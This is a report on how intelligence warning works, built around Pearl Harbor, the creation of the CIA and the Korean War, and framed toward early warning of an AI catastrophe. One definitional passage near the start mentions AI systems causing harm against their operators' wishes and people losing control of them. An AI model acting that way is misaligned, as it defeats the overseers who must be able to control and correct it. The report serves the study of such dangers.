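# Who Owns the Warning: Intelligence Reform after Pearl Harbor and 9/11, and Early Warning of an AI Catastrophe

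## What warning is and what it means to own it

In government and intelligence work, a warning is notice of a serious danger, given to people who can act on it while there is still time. American thinking about how to organise warning grew out of two surprise attacks, Japan's on the naval base at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, and al-Qaeda's on New York and Washington on September 11, 2001. Official investigators reached much the same conclusion about both, that people in the government had evidence of the danger but no single office had the job of putting it together.

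After Pearl Harbor, a joint committee of Congress wrote of the "pitfalls of divided responsibility" and asked for a complete merger of Army and Navy intelligence. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's short-lived forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, quotes the committee. After 9/11, *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician over them. When the Commission asked who had been responsible for managing the pursuit of two future hijackers across Asia, one answer it reached was that "everyone had the job".

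The same question arises for artificial intelligence, where private companies hold much of the evidence. In this report, an AI catastrophe is an event, or a quick chain of events, in which AI systems cause death or destruction on the scale of a major attack, or in which people lose control of AI systems to the point that nobody can soon undo the harm. The term covers harm that people do with AI systems and harm that the systems do against their operators' wishes, but not slower problems such as lost jobs.

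### Five steps and five ways to fail

Warning takes five steps. Somebody collects evidence, somebody pools it with what others hold, somebody judges what it means, somebody tells a person with the power to act, and that person acts. Any one of these steps can fail while the rest go well, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a company runs an old dam above a town. Its engineers measure the water seeping through the wall, the weather service forecasts rain, a county safety officer has to judge the danger, and only the mayor can order an evacuation. One night the dam fails and the town floods.

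Perhaps collection failed because the company had stopped reading its gauges in February to save money. Perhaps the gauges worked but pooling failed, because the company knew only that seepage was slightly up, the weather service knew only that a wet week was coming, and neither fact looked alarming alone. Perhaps the safety officer had both facts but misjudged them, since seepage rises every spring and the wall had always held. She may have judged correctly but told the mayor in the ninth paragraph of a monthly bulletin. Or she may have telephoned him, and he may have understood but decided to wait until morning because he had evacuated the town the year before for nothing.

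The flood looks the same in all five versions, but the repairs are very different. A new office that gathers everybody's readings would probably save the town in the second version, might do nothing in the third, and would certainly do nothing in the fifth. According to Johnathan Proctor's *The Warning Renaissance* (2024), CIA writers have called the sequence a "fragile chain of warning" because a break at any link is enough to make the warning fail.

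Proctor, an intelligence officer with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote his study as a fellow of the National Intelligence University, the degree-granting school of the American intelligence agencies. He complained that decades of manuals and memoirs had left practitioners without an agreed account of what warning is. He sorted the existing literature and a round of expert consultations into themes, and drew seven principles from them. Warning counters surprise. It takes a mindset that attends more to what is possible than to what is probable. It has to arrive in time for leaders to make a decision and carry it out. It covers the whole work of finding, ranking and tracking threats. It is an explicit communication, it aims to persuade, and it depends on the relationship between intelligence officers and policymakers.

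Proctor attributes part of the confusion to the word "warning", which practitioners use for a mission, a message and a habit of mind. In the safety officer's case, the mission is the night shift in her office, the message is her telephone call, and the habit of mind is her readiness to ask what could go wrong this April when nothing went wrong in the last thirty. Proctor divides the mission into four functions. Exploratory warning scans for new threats and informs strategy and budgets. Transition warning follows a known threat closely so that leaders know when to put a plan into action. Dynamic warning supports people who are already moving forces in a crisis. Explicit warning is the work of making sure that the message reaches and persuades those with the authority to act. Giving that work its own name is useful because an officer can reach the right judgement and file it without warning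 anyone.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a serious danger is developing, given early enough for leaders to change policy or preparations. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack or failure is imminent or under way. For the dam, a report in September that the wall is weakening and needs rebuilding would be strategic warning, and a telephone call at two in the morning saying that the wall is about to give way would be tactical warning.

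Jack Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, written for the agency's training school, makes nearly the same distinction. Tactical warning concerns when, where and how an adversary will strike. Strategic warning concerns changes in the level or character of a threat that should make officials reassess their readiness. Other writers distinguish the two by the rank of the person who receives the warning, or by how far ahead the warning looks. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who wrote a history of warning institutions, put the horizon of strategic warning at six months to two years. Proctor finds the two terms so muddled that he would phase them out. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two kinds of warning leave leaders with different things to do, and tactical warning comes too late for slow work such as rebuilding a dam.

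The distinction also changes what counts as success. Davis cites a standard that a working group on intelligence reform proposed in 1996, which judges warning after an attack more by whether the country was at the right level of readiness than by whether anyone was surprised. Good preparation can limit the damage even when the prediction of timing is wrong.

### Signals, noise and false alarms

The terms "signals" and "noise" come from *Pearl Harbor* by Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Signals are the evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the mass of other evidence. Noise can be accurate. Much of it in 1941 pointed to a Japanese advance southward, which Japan also carried out. Nobody can tell signals from noise with confidence beforehand. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", Wohlstetter wrote,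 in a passage that the 9/11 Commission quoted at the start of its own judgement of the officials of 2001.

The drawback of pooling is that an office that receives every signal also receives all the noise. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator before September 11, told the Commission that there had been tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings of terrorist threats.

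An office facing that much noise can err by warning of a disaster that does not come, which is a false alarm, or by failing to warn of one that does, which is a missed alarm. When the danger is rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the dam has one dangerous week in ten years, or about one in 520, and the safety officer has a test that flags 95 per cent of dangerous weeks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Over the decade she will raise about 26 false alarms (519 × 0.05) and probably one true one. She can make the test stricter and warn the mayor less often, but she will then be more likely to miss the dangerous week.

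Accuracy is a poor guide to how well someone warns. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts 1978) repeats a story about a retired British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Year after year, colleagues brought him predictions of war, and he denied them all. He said he was "only wrong twice". He missed both world wars, yet counted by the year he was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

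Writers on intelligence disagree about how much harm false alarms do. Proctor cites the intelligence scholar Robert Clark, who holds that leaders forgive a false alarm far more easily than a miss, and others who hold that repeated alarms dull everyone's reactions. Betts gives an example that supports the second view. In May 1973, the command of Israel's chief of staff thought an attack fairly likely. None came, and he lost credibility, so he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Some apparent false alarms are also successful warnings, because an attacker who sees that he has lost surprise may call off the predicted attack. Davis describes the resulting dilemma for analysts, who warn too late if they wait for hard evidence but may not convince officials without it.

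Decision-makers can hear a warning and still not act on it. Henry Kissinger, the former national security adviser, reputedly told an intelligence officer, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." The remark is awkward for Western intelligence services, because they are supposed to stay out of policy, and a warning that has to persuade comes close to advocacy. The Pentagon's handbook on warning, as Proctor reports, sets a more modest aim, which is to make a decision possible, including a decision to do nothing. That seems right, because the mayor has one budget and limited public patience, and he may have sound reasons for waiting. Inaction alone therefore does not show that the warning failed. The 9/11 Commission found that in the summer of 2001 the director of central intelligence and the counterterrorism staff did their utmost to sound a loud alarm, but that the government did not mobilise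 as it had before the millennium celebrations eighteen months earlier.

### Four tests of a warning owner

Who, then, owned the warning about the dam? "Warning owner" is this reference's own working term, and the four tests that define it are a working definition too, put together from the ways in which responsibility went missing before the two attacks. An office owns a warning if it has:

1. *Access.* It can see the relevant evidence wherever that evidence sits, without waiting for the holder to offer it.
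2. *Duty.* Judging that evidence for danger is its named job, whether or not anyone has asked it a question.
3. *Voice.* It can speak directly to someone with the power to act.
4. *Accountability.* If it fails, outsiders can establish what it knew and whom it told, and the failure has consequences for it.

A safety officer who sees the company's gauge readings only when the company chooses to send them fails the test of access. The 9/11 Commission found a similar problem in every missed opportunity it examined, where nobody in charge of the case could get intelligence from whichever part of the government held it.

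Duty is easier to overlook, because agencies that cooperate can seem to be sharing it. In *How to do it?*, its report's chapter on reorganisation, the Commission distinguished cooperation from joint action. Agencies cooperate when one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help. If no agency defines the problem, they have nothing to cooperate on. Gentry and Gordon similarly criticise the practice of treating every analyst as a warning analyst, which they say the American agencies adopted after abolishing the post of national intelligence officer for warning. They worry that analysts' daily work squeezes out a task that belongs to all of them.

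An office lacks voice if it can only issue a monthly bulletin, or if its every message passes through a superior who may soften it. Accountability depends on records. The Central Intelligence Group noted that the Pearl Harbor committee found no way to determine whether a particular official had seen a particular decoded Japanese message. The committee therefore could not always say where a warning had stopped. The records have to cover false alarms as well as misses, because an office penalized only for its misses will warn about everything, and people will soon stop listening.

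Two offices could each pass all four tests, and whether two owners are better than one is a separate question. The tests also do not cover the fifth step. Even if the safety officer had access, duty, voice and perfect records, the mayor could still wait until morning.

### Betts's case against reorganisation

Betts, a political scientist who had worked briefly on the staff of the National Security Council, argued in his article that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures. His reasons were that ambiguous evidence keeps judgements ambivalent, and that the reforms made after each disaster weaken over time. Most of his argument concerns leaders. He held that in the major failures, analysts had usually detected the relevant facts, and the people above them had heard correct estimates and dismissed them. Because analysis and decision-making happen together and shape each other, he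 saw no way to separate a failure of intelligence from a failure of policy.

Betts considered the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, official devil's advocates and the consolidation of agencies, and judged that each was either impractical for busy leaders or created new problems while solving old ones. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials went wrong partly because they looked at the latest raw reports and neglected the finished analysis. In the 1973 Middle East war, the main error was discounting warning signs in favor of a finished analysis that made war look unlikely. A rule that prevented either mistake would have encouraged the other. Betts also thought that giving every side of an argument an equal hearing strengthens the wrong arguments along with the right ones, and leaves leaders who are not experts to choose between experts who disagree.

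Even the Pearl Harbor committee, which wanted intelligence centralised, lends him some support. It gave only "partial credence" to witnesses who blamed the system, reasoning that no amount of coordination makes up for a lack of alertness and imagination. The 9/11 Commission sorted its findings into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and the missing attending physician falls only under management.

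Still, the argument proves less than its subtitle, "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable", suggests. Even if failures will always happen, they may happen less often under some arrangements, and a reform that is a mixed blessing may still be worth making. A leader can dismiss a correct estimate only if somebody has made one and brought it to him. In the second version of the flood nobody had, so the mayor's psychology played no part. Betts is most persuasive about the fifth step and about the ambiguity that complicates the third. He has less to say against reforms aimed at the second and fourth steps, where access and voice matter.

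We cannot determine how much such reforms can achieve by counting cases. Davis observes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a tally of strategic warnings that worked. Cynthia Grabo explains why in *Warning Intelligence*: "A non-event attracts no attention." Investigators have therefore mostly documented failures. From these we can learn at which step a warning broke down, and whether an office that had better access or could speak more directly would have prevented the failure, but not how often such offices succeed.

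## Pearl Harbor: intelligence divided among the Army, the Navy and the State Department

Investigators have documented Pearl Harbor more fully than any other warning failure. At 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, December 7, 1941, more than 300 Japanese planes from six aircraft carriers attacked Oahu, Hawaii. In under two hours they sank or badly damaged eight battleships and caused 3,435 American casualties, according to the joint congressional committee's report, *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946). *Doing It Until We Got It Right* (2023), a short history by the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, says that seven other inquiries preceded the committee's.

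Four officers figure in all of them. In Washington, General George Marshall was the Army's chief of staff and Admiral Harold Stark was chief of naval operations. In Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces that had to defend the fleet in harbor. The Army and the Navy were separate departments, each reporting directly to the President. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) noted that only he could make them work together.

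### Who held what in 1941

The most valuable evidence came from MAGIC, the cover name for what Army and Navy codebreakers jointly learned from Japanese diplomatic messages. From September 1940 they could read PURPLE, the machine cipher Japan reserved for its most sensitive diplomatic traffic, as well as simpler systems its consulates used. They could not read most of the Japanese Navy's codes. MAGIC therefore kept President Roosevelt informed about Japan's diplomacy but, as the NSA history points out, not about its military plans.

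Few officials saw the decrypts. A cover sheet that the Office of Naval Intelligence (1941) used in May of that year allowed only five men in the Navy Department to read them, from Secretary Frank Knox down to the head of the Far East section. General Hayes Kroner, who ran the intelligence branch of the Army's intelligence division, testified that he never had permission to read MAGIC, although a subordinate of his carried it to those who did. The FBI, whose job included catching spies, never learned that on February 15, 1941, Tokyo had sent its embassy in Washington a detailed list of the espionage information it wanted. According to the Central Intelligence Group, the joint committee concluded that officials had come to treat the secret of the broken codes as more important than the contents of the messages.

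Hawaii received summaries of some decrypts in the first half of 1941 and very little afterwards. William Friedman, who had led the Army's codebreakers, explained why in *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* (1957). Washington feared that spies among the thousands of Japanese nationals on Oahu would discover that the United States was reading Japanese messages. Translators were also scarce. The Navy kept a PURPLE machine in the Philippines because it thought an enemy might cut those islands off, but Hawaii seemed the last place Japan would attack. The belief that Hawaii was safe therefore helped keep its commanders from seeing evidence that might have changed that belief. Friedman thought both services' codes were secure enough to carry the important messages to Hawaii.

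Kimmel had his own source in the naval radio units in Hawaii and the Philippines, which tracked Japanese warships by their call signs and by direction finding, without reading their messages. His intelligence officer gave him the results daily. Admiral Kent Hewitt's inquiry found in *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack* (1945) that he depended mainly on what Stark chose to send for diplomatic news. On December 1 the Japanese fleet changed its call signs only a month after the previous change, instead of the usual six. The next day the intelligence officer told Kimmel that he had no reliable information on four aircraft carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. The committee later judged that radio intelligence had given some of the best clues to when, and to a degree where, Japan might strike.

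On January 27, 1941, Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, cabled the State Department that the Peruvian minister had heard of a Japanese plan for a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble broke out with the United States. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* (2025), the warning went unheeded because the United States had neither agents in Japan to check it nor an independent agency to interpret it. Naval intelligence forwarded the warning to Kimmel on February 1, commenting that it did not believe such rumors.

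Yet on January 24 Knox, the secretary of the Navy, had written to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that a conflict with Japan might begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or the base at Pearl Harbor. He ranked bombing from the air as the most likely and most serious form of attack. Within about a week of his letter, the Navy's intelligence office dismissed a report of such an attack. The Navy Court of Inquiry of 1944, whose report Congress printed in *Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946), found that Kimmel and Short both received copies of Knox's letter.

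News of the negotiations with Japan was not readily shared either. *Time*'s *Pearl Harbor Report* said the Army's board of inquiry complained that Stimson himself had to go to Secretary of State Cordell Hull to learn that the talks had in effect ended.

### The Navy's quarrel over who judged the evidence

Two offices in the Navy Department claimed the job of interpreting intelligence. Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, who took over the War Plans Division in October 1940, held that the Office of Naval Intelligence should collect and pass on facts and that his own division should judge what an enemy would do. Captain Alan Kirk, the director of naval intelligence for much of 1941, wanted his officers to interpret what they collected, but Stark sided with Turner.

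Turner's division also appealed more to the better officers. *Planning for War With Germany or Japan or Both*, a chapter on his career, records that many of the Navy's best officers welcomed a posting to War Plans, and that all but one of its regular heads since 1922 had gone on to become admirals. The joint committee found that intelligence, by contrast, was "just another tour of duty".

In February 1941 Kimmel wrote to Stark that if anyone doubted whose job it was to keep him informed, Stark should "kindly fix that responsibility". Stark answered that the Office of Naval Intelligence knew its duty. But the director of naval intelligence and the head of his Far East section, who knew what the decrypts contained, did not know enough about what War Plans was sending to the outposts, and so had little control over the warnings. Turner and Stark, who did control the warnings, wrongly believed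 that Kimmel was receiving MAGIC, and neither of them checked in more than six months.

Robert Piacine, an Air Force intelligence officer, adds in *Pearl Harbor: Failure of Intelligence?* (1997) that senior Navy Department officials turned down requests from the intelligence staff to forward information to Hawaii.

### The messages about ship positions

On September 24, 1941, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each. The Army had a translation by October 9. Writers later named this the "bomb plot" message because a bomber pilot would want a plan of the berths. On November 15, Tokyo called relations with the United States critical and told the consulate to send the ship reports at irregular times, at least twice a week, and to take extra care with secrecy. American translators finished translating that message on December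 3.

Nobody sent either message to Kimmel or Short. No high-ranking officer in Washington saw the significance the messages have in hindsight, which was partly excusable because Japanese agents were also reporting on naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. The committee held that the messages showed a particular interest in the fleet's base, and that the intelligence and war plans divisions should have asked why and told the commanders in Hawaii, but it would not say that the messages amounted to a bombing plan. Japanese officers interrogated after the war did not list the berthing plan among the information their attacking force had used.

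Other messages sat untranslated until after the attack, including Tokyo's first question about some of the fleet's defenses in the harbor. According to Friedman, intercept stations sent much of their material to Washington by post because the radio circuits could not carry it all, and a handful of translators had to keep up with Japanese embassies and consulates all over the world. Nobody gave the Honolulu messages priority. Friedman thought this was evidence against the claim that Roosevelt knowingly let the attack happen, since conspirators would have wanted to read those messages first.

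### The warnings of November 27

By late November, Washington expected war. On November 27 Stark sent Kimmel a dispatch that began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." Stark wrote that Japan would probably move within days. He listed the Philippines, the Malay peninsula and Borneo as possible targets but did not mention Hawaii. He ordered a defensive deployment.

The message to Short went out the same day over Marshall's name. It told him that negotiations appeared to be over and that hostile action was possible at any moment. Washington wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. Short was to carry out reconnaissance without alarming the public, tell only the minimum number of essential officers, and report what he had done. A heading in the committee's report refers to the "Do-Don't" character of this dispatch. A separate Army message that day warned of sabotage.

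Short replied that he had alerted his command to prevent sabotage and was in liaison with the Navy. He had chosen the lowest of his three alert levels. Parking aircraft close together where sentries could watch them made sense against saboteurs, but it also made the aircraft easy targets from the air.

Ten days before the attack, Short sent a plainly worded reply to the people who had asked for it. General Leonard Gerow, the head of the Army's War Plans Division, later testified that he took it for an answer to the separate message about sabotage. Nobody wrote back, and Short took the silence as approval. The committee found that War Plans had failed in its "direct responsibility" to tell Short that he had not properly alerted Hawaii.

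Between December 3 and December 6, the Navy told Kimmel four times that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes and confidential papers. Almost every witness later called this the most significant sign of war in those days. Kimmel did not tell Short, and said that he had not thought the news vitally important. Short testified that it would have affected him "more than any other matter" and led him to order a more serious alert. The committee called Kimmel's silence "inexcusable". It also heard evidence that Short's assistant intelligence officer had learned of the destruction from naval sources and the FBI and had told Short, though the minority considered that unproven.

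Short's own judgement was also doubtful. On the evening of December 6, the same young assistant brought him an FBI transcript of a telephone call between Honolulu and Japan about aircraft flights, searchlights and ships. Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". The Navy also had the transcript, but set it aside for further study without telling Kimmel.

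### The last morning

In Washington, the codebreakers had most of a long Japanese reply to the American negotiating position by the evening of December 6, but subordinates did not get it to Marshall or Stark that night. The next morning the codebreakers decoded an instruction to deliver the reply at exactly one o'clock, which was 7:30 in Honolulu. Marshall saw the instruction late in the morning and at once wrote a warning to the Pacific commands. Stark at first hesitated to send anything because he thought the outposts were already alert and did not want to confuse them.

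The Army's radio could not reach Hawaii, so Colonel Edward French, who ran the message center, sent the warning by commercial telegraph. He did not tell Marshall about the problem. The warning reached Short after the attack was over.

*Time*'s *How Pearl Harbor Happened* gives the timings on Oahu. A suspicious object appeared off the harbor entrance at 6:30. It was a small submarine, which the destroyer *Ward* and a patrol plane sank between 6:33 and 6:45, and the report reached the naval watch officer at 7:12. According to a report by Knox that Congress included in its hearings, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who was responsible for the base's naval defenses, wondered whether it might be the start of an attack but dismissed the idea because there had been so many mistaken submarine contacts before. Nobody told Short about the submarine.

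The Army had its own signal at 7:02, when two privates at the Opana radar station, on the northern tip of the island, picked up a large formation of aircraft more than 130 miles out. They telephoned the information center, where the lieutenant on duty assumed the planes were American bombers due from California and told the privates not to worry.

Neither report proved much alone. A hostile submarine at the harbor mouth and a mass of unidentified planes approaching from the north would have been harder to explain away together, and at 7:12 there were still 43 minutes before the attack. But no one on Oahu received both reports. The services still did not share what they knew after the bombs fell. The Army plotted the radar track of the raiders back out to the north, which showed where to search for the carriers, but Kimmel said he did not receive it for two days.

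### What each commander took for granted

The two commands had divided the defense of Oahu, and each assumed that the other was doing its share. Short wrongly believed that the Navy was flying long-range reconnaissance, and Kimmel wrongly believed that Short had put the radar, the anti-aircraft guns and the fighters on alert.

Inquiries disagreed about how this could have happened. The Navy Court found that Kimmel and Short were friends who met often, and that each knew about the other's measures "to a degree sufficient for all useful purposes". The joint committee called liaison between the services in Hawaii "completely ineffective". The Department of Defense's later review found that the two men got on well but thought it improper to inquire into each other's professional business, which makes both descriptions understandable. Kimmel apparently never asked in detail about Short's plans.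 The committee's view fits the events better, since it is hard to call Kimmel's information sufficient when he was wrong about whether the guns were on alert. The court had also cleared Kimmel entirely.

The commanders in Hawaii had planned for a possible air raid but did not expect one that week, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the mistake. In March 1941 the air commanders of the two services there, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, had written a joint estimate that foresaw a surprise air attack with no prior warning from intelligence. Three years later Kimmel told the Army's board that he had had no reason to expect an air attack, and Martin said much the same. In *Critical Period* (1944), the board contrasted their testimony with their earlier papers.

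Shortages also contributed. Bloch had no aircraft of his own for distant patrols, and the Navy Department had refused his requests for more. But Kimmel and Short could have checked each other's state of alert without new equipment.

### What Congress concluded

The majority of the joint committee placed the ultimate and direct responsibility on the Hawaiian commands, for "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty". It also blamed the intelligence and war plans divisions in Washington. The committee drew up a long list of organizational principles, including that superiors should take nothing for granted when they alert subordinates. It said that headquarters, when unsure whether to send information to an outpost, should send it with a best estimate of what it means. It also said that officers with a talent for intelligence should be able to stay in it without losing promotions.

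The committee wanted the two intelligence services merged, but Congress never did this. In 1947 it created the Central Intelligence Agency alongside them.

Two Republican senators, Homer Ferguson and Owen Brewster, dissented. They agreed that Kimmel, Short, Marshall, Stark and Gerow had failed, but they also blamed Roosevelt, Stimson and Knox. They held Hull responsible for the diplomatic situation but noted that he was outside the military chain of command. *Time* included Hull among those the minority blamed, while the NSA's summary leaves him out. The Central Intelligence Group found nothing in the dissent that materially changed the majority's account of intelligence.

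In their dissent, the senators held Roosevelt responsible for failing to make the War and Navy Departments cooperate in evaluating information and sending clear orders to Hawaii. The charge has some merit, since only he had authority over both. But a president cannot read every decrypt or check every reply, and the senators did not say who should have done this for him.

### Did nobody own the warning?

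Too many people were each responsible for part of the warning, so the claim that no one owned it is not literally true. Stark had said that the Office of Naval Intelligence was responsible for keeping Kimmel informed, and the committee held that intelligence officers had a duty to evaluate MAGIC and send out estimates.

No office, though, met all four tests of a warning owner. The Hawaiian commanders had a duty to defend the fleet but lacked access to the decrypts. Naval intelligence had access, but Stark had made someone else responsible for judging enemy intentions. Turner's War Plans Division came closest, since it saw MAGIC, claimed the duty to interpret it and could draft dispatches to the fleet. But its main work was planning for a war in two oceans, it had no authority over the Army, and it misunderstood what its own commander in Hawaii was receiving. Accountability was weak in every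 office because there was no record of who had read which decrypt.

Wohlstetter blamed noise more than a lack of relevant evidence. Besides the true signs of a move southward, other signs suggested an attack on the Soviet Union, and people noticed what fit the danger they already expected. She also observed that no person or agency ever had all the signals at one time, so her account is consistent with the complaint about divided responsibility. But she doubted that pooling the signals would have produced certainty, and she concluded that defenses have to work without it.

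Noise is a good explanation for how the ship-position messages were handled and why Bloch discounted the *Ward*'s report. It explains much less about what happened to Short's reply, because the reply's importance could be recognized without hindsight.

A stronger objection is that no message named the target. Marshall wrote in 1944 that the diplomatic decrypts did not mention Japan's intentions toward Hawaii until a last message, which reached American hands on December 8. Friedman pointed out that the British had been reading PURPLE since January 1941 and depended on the Pacific Fleet, yet did not foresee the attack either. Major General Charles Willoughby, General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief in the Pacific, disagreed. In 1945 he swore that the messages from November 14 onward would have led a competent intelligence officer to the "inescapable conclusion" that Pearl Harbor was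 a target. But he wrote that with hindsight. MacArthur's forces in the Philippines had a PURPLE machine, and he still lost most of his aircraft on the ground hours after hearing about Hawaii.

Better evidence existed in the Japanese Navy's coded messages. According to the foreword to a study by Frederick Parker in the NSA's *United States Cryptologic History*, translations made only in 1945 pointed to a large carrier force with an objective in the Pacific far from both Indochina and the Philippines. Nobody could yet read these messages in 1941, so a warning office could not have pooled the evidence in them.

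However, Kimmel and Short did not need to know the target to prepare for an attack. By November 27 they had been told that war was close, and both had papers on file describing an air raid. Piacine therefore blames the disaster on poor leadership and flawed command relationships, and denies that intelligence failed. He separates leadership from intelligence too sharply, because in 1941 the war planners were judging the intelligence and writing the warnings. An office that could see both services' evidence and contact both commanders directly would probably not have found the carriers, but it could have read Short's reply and asked him why he was guarding only against saboteurs.

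## The Central Intelligence Agency after 1947 and its first test in Korea

The Central Intelligence Agency came into existence on September 18, 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Congress gave it the job of putting together intelligence from the whole government, which nobody had held in 1941. Less than three years later North Korea invaded South Korea, and five months after that a Chinese army drove American troops back from the Chinese border. The agency's analysts had written about both dangers beforehand, but they had not told the President that either attack was likely.

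### From the Pearl Harbor report to the Act

When the joint committee published its report in July 1946, the Central Intelligence Group was a few months old. Its legislative liaison branch searched the report for lessons about intelligence and sent the director a study on August 22. The study's first main point was the committee's finding that intelligence work needs central authority and a clear division of responsibilities. Other main points included merging Army and Navy intelligence and changing the law on wiretapping.

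The committee had not asked for a civilian agency, so the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center is only loosely right to say that the committee recommended centralising American intelligence operations.

President Truman acted before the committee reported. In the autumn of 1945 he disbanded the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, and in early 1946 he set up the Central Intelligence Group by a directive that the CIA later published. Under the directive, the departments' own agencies would "continue to collect, evaluate, correlate and disseminate departmental intelligence". Congress put almost the same words into the 1947 law. That clause did more than any other to limit the new agency, and it predated the report that Congress was supposedly answering.

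### The intelligence clauses and the four tests

Section 102 of U.S. Congress' *National Security Act of 1947* (1949), a print that includes later amendments, sets out the agency's powers. Congress placed the agency under the National Security Council, which the President chairs and which includes the secretaries of state and defense. The agency was to advise the Council on the government's intelligence activities and recommend ways to coordinate them. It was also to "correlate and evaluate" intelligence relating to national security and get it to the right people in the government. It could run services that the other agencies needed in common and take on further tasks that the Council gave it.

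Congress had made one agency responsible for correlating reports, which means comparing what different offices hold, and for evaluating them, which means judging their significance. These are the second and third steps of warning. But Congress also barred the agency from police work and internal security, and it let the departments continue their own intelligence work. It did not define where departmental intelligence ended and national intelligence began, so a report on the North Korean army, for example, could be either.

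The agency did worst on access of the four tests of a warning owner. The director could inspect a department's intelligence only as far as the Council recommended and the President approved. Two of the main holders of intelligence sat on the Council, so they helped decide how much of it the agency would see. The FBI had to hand over information essential to national security, but only when the director asked in writing, and he could hardly ask for information he did not know the Bureau had.

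The agency had a standing duty to judge evidence, although section 102 never uses the word "warning". On paper it also had strong influence, because its director answered to the National Security Council, which the President chaired. In practice, Truman did not attend the Council's meetings until after the Korean invasion, according to the CIA's *Baptism by Fire*, a collection of essays and documents on the war. He preferred short daily and weekly summaries, which analysts compiled mostly from State Department and military reports. Accountability had improved since 1941, because there was now a single director, confirmed by the Senate, whom the President could replace. But section 102 did not require anyone to record who had received which warning.

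### Zegart's argument that the agency was weak by design

In *Flawed by Design* (1999), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that this weakness was no accident. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments each had their own intelligence work to protect, so the agency got the job of central intelligence without the legal authority to do it. Zegart puts much of the blame on valued features of American democracy, such as frequent elections, the separation of powers and political compromise. These constrain the president and give members of Congress little reason to design a good foreign policy agency.

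Section 102 fits her argument well. Its proviso on departmental intelligence protected the armed services and the State Department, and its rule about written requests protected the Justice Department's FBI.

Her argument also counts against reading the *National Security Act of 1947* mainly as an answer to Pearl Harbor. So does its long title, which lists a Secretary of Defense, a National Military Establishment and three military departments but does not mention intelligence. The law's main purpose was to reorganise the armed forces. However, a government commission under former president Herbert Hoover concluded in 1955 that the CIA's existence could be attributed to the Pearl Harbor attack. Both readings can be partly right, since the attack explains why officials wanted a central agency, while the departments' interests better explain its limits.

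None of this establishes that a stronger agency would have warned better.

### June 1950: North Korea invades

Korea was a low priority in Washington before the war. The CIA had only a few officers there, and none of them reported to its analysts in the Office of Research and Estimates. Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War* (2025) adds that American codebreakers had made no sustained effort to intercept North Korean communications, because the country was too low a priority and they had no listening positions to spare.

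The CIA's analysts gave their best warning sixteen months before the invasion. On February 28, 1949, they wrote that withdrawing American troops from South Korea that spring "would probably in time be followed by an invasion", and that keeping a moderate force there would discourage one. The State Department, the Navy and the Air Force agreed. Army intelligence dissented, calling an invasion possible but not probable, and the Army had long wanted to bring its soldiers home. This was strategic warning, because the analysts told leaders what danger would follow from a decision they had not yet carried out. The leaders still withdrew the remaining 8,000 troops in June.

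There was no tactical warning of the North Korean invasion. According to *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001), an article in the CIA's own journal, the agency reported in the weeks before it that North Korea was clearing civilians from the border, reserving transport for the military and moving infantry and tanks forward. On June 19 CIA analysts issued an estimate that the North could seize parts of the South but probably could not destroy the government there without Soviet or Chinese help. They did not expect such help, because they believed Moscow did not want a general war. The State Department and all three military intelligence services concurred. The next day the agency reported that the North could invade at any time, and Truman and the secretaries of state and defense received copies. The invasion began on June 25.

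The director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later claimed that the agency had warned the government as late as June 20. The agency had warned that North Korea was able to attack, which is much less useful than a warning that it was likely to.

Rose blames the miss on a belief shared by officials throughout Washington that Moscow made all of North Korea's decisions. But Rose also reports that the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, took his invasion plan to Stalin in early 1950 and that Stalin approved it. The analysts were therefore right to think that Moscow's attitude mattered, but they wrongly assumed that Stalin would support an invasion only if he was ready for a world war.

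Divided responsibility explains little of this failure. No department had a decisive message, because codebreakers had barely monitored North Korean communications. The departments had also all endorsed the same wrong assumption. A stronger CIA might have insisted on more collection, but its analysts had not treated Korea as exceptional either. The CIA had also resisted a 1949 State Department proposal for an interdepartmental Watch Committee, arguing that watching for war was its own task. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* recounts that officials were still negotiating the committee's charter when North Korea invaded.

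### October and November 1950: China intervenes

In September, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean army. The army collapsed, and Washington allowed him to advance into North Korea as long as there was no sign of major Chinese or Soviet intervention. His orders therefore depended on what intelligence officers concluded about China.

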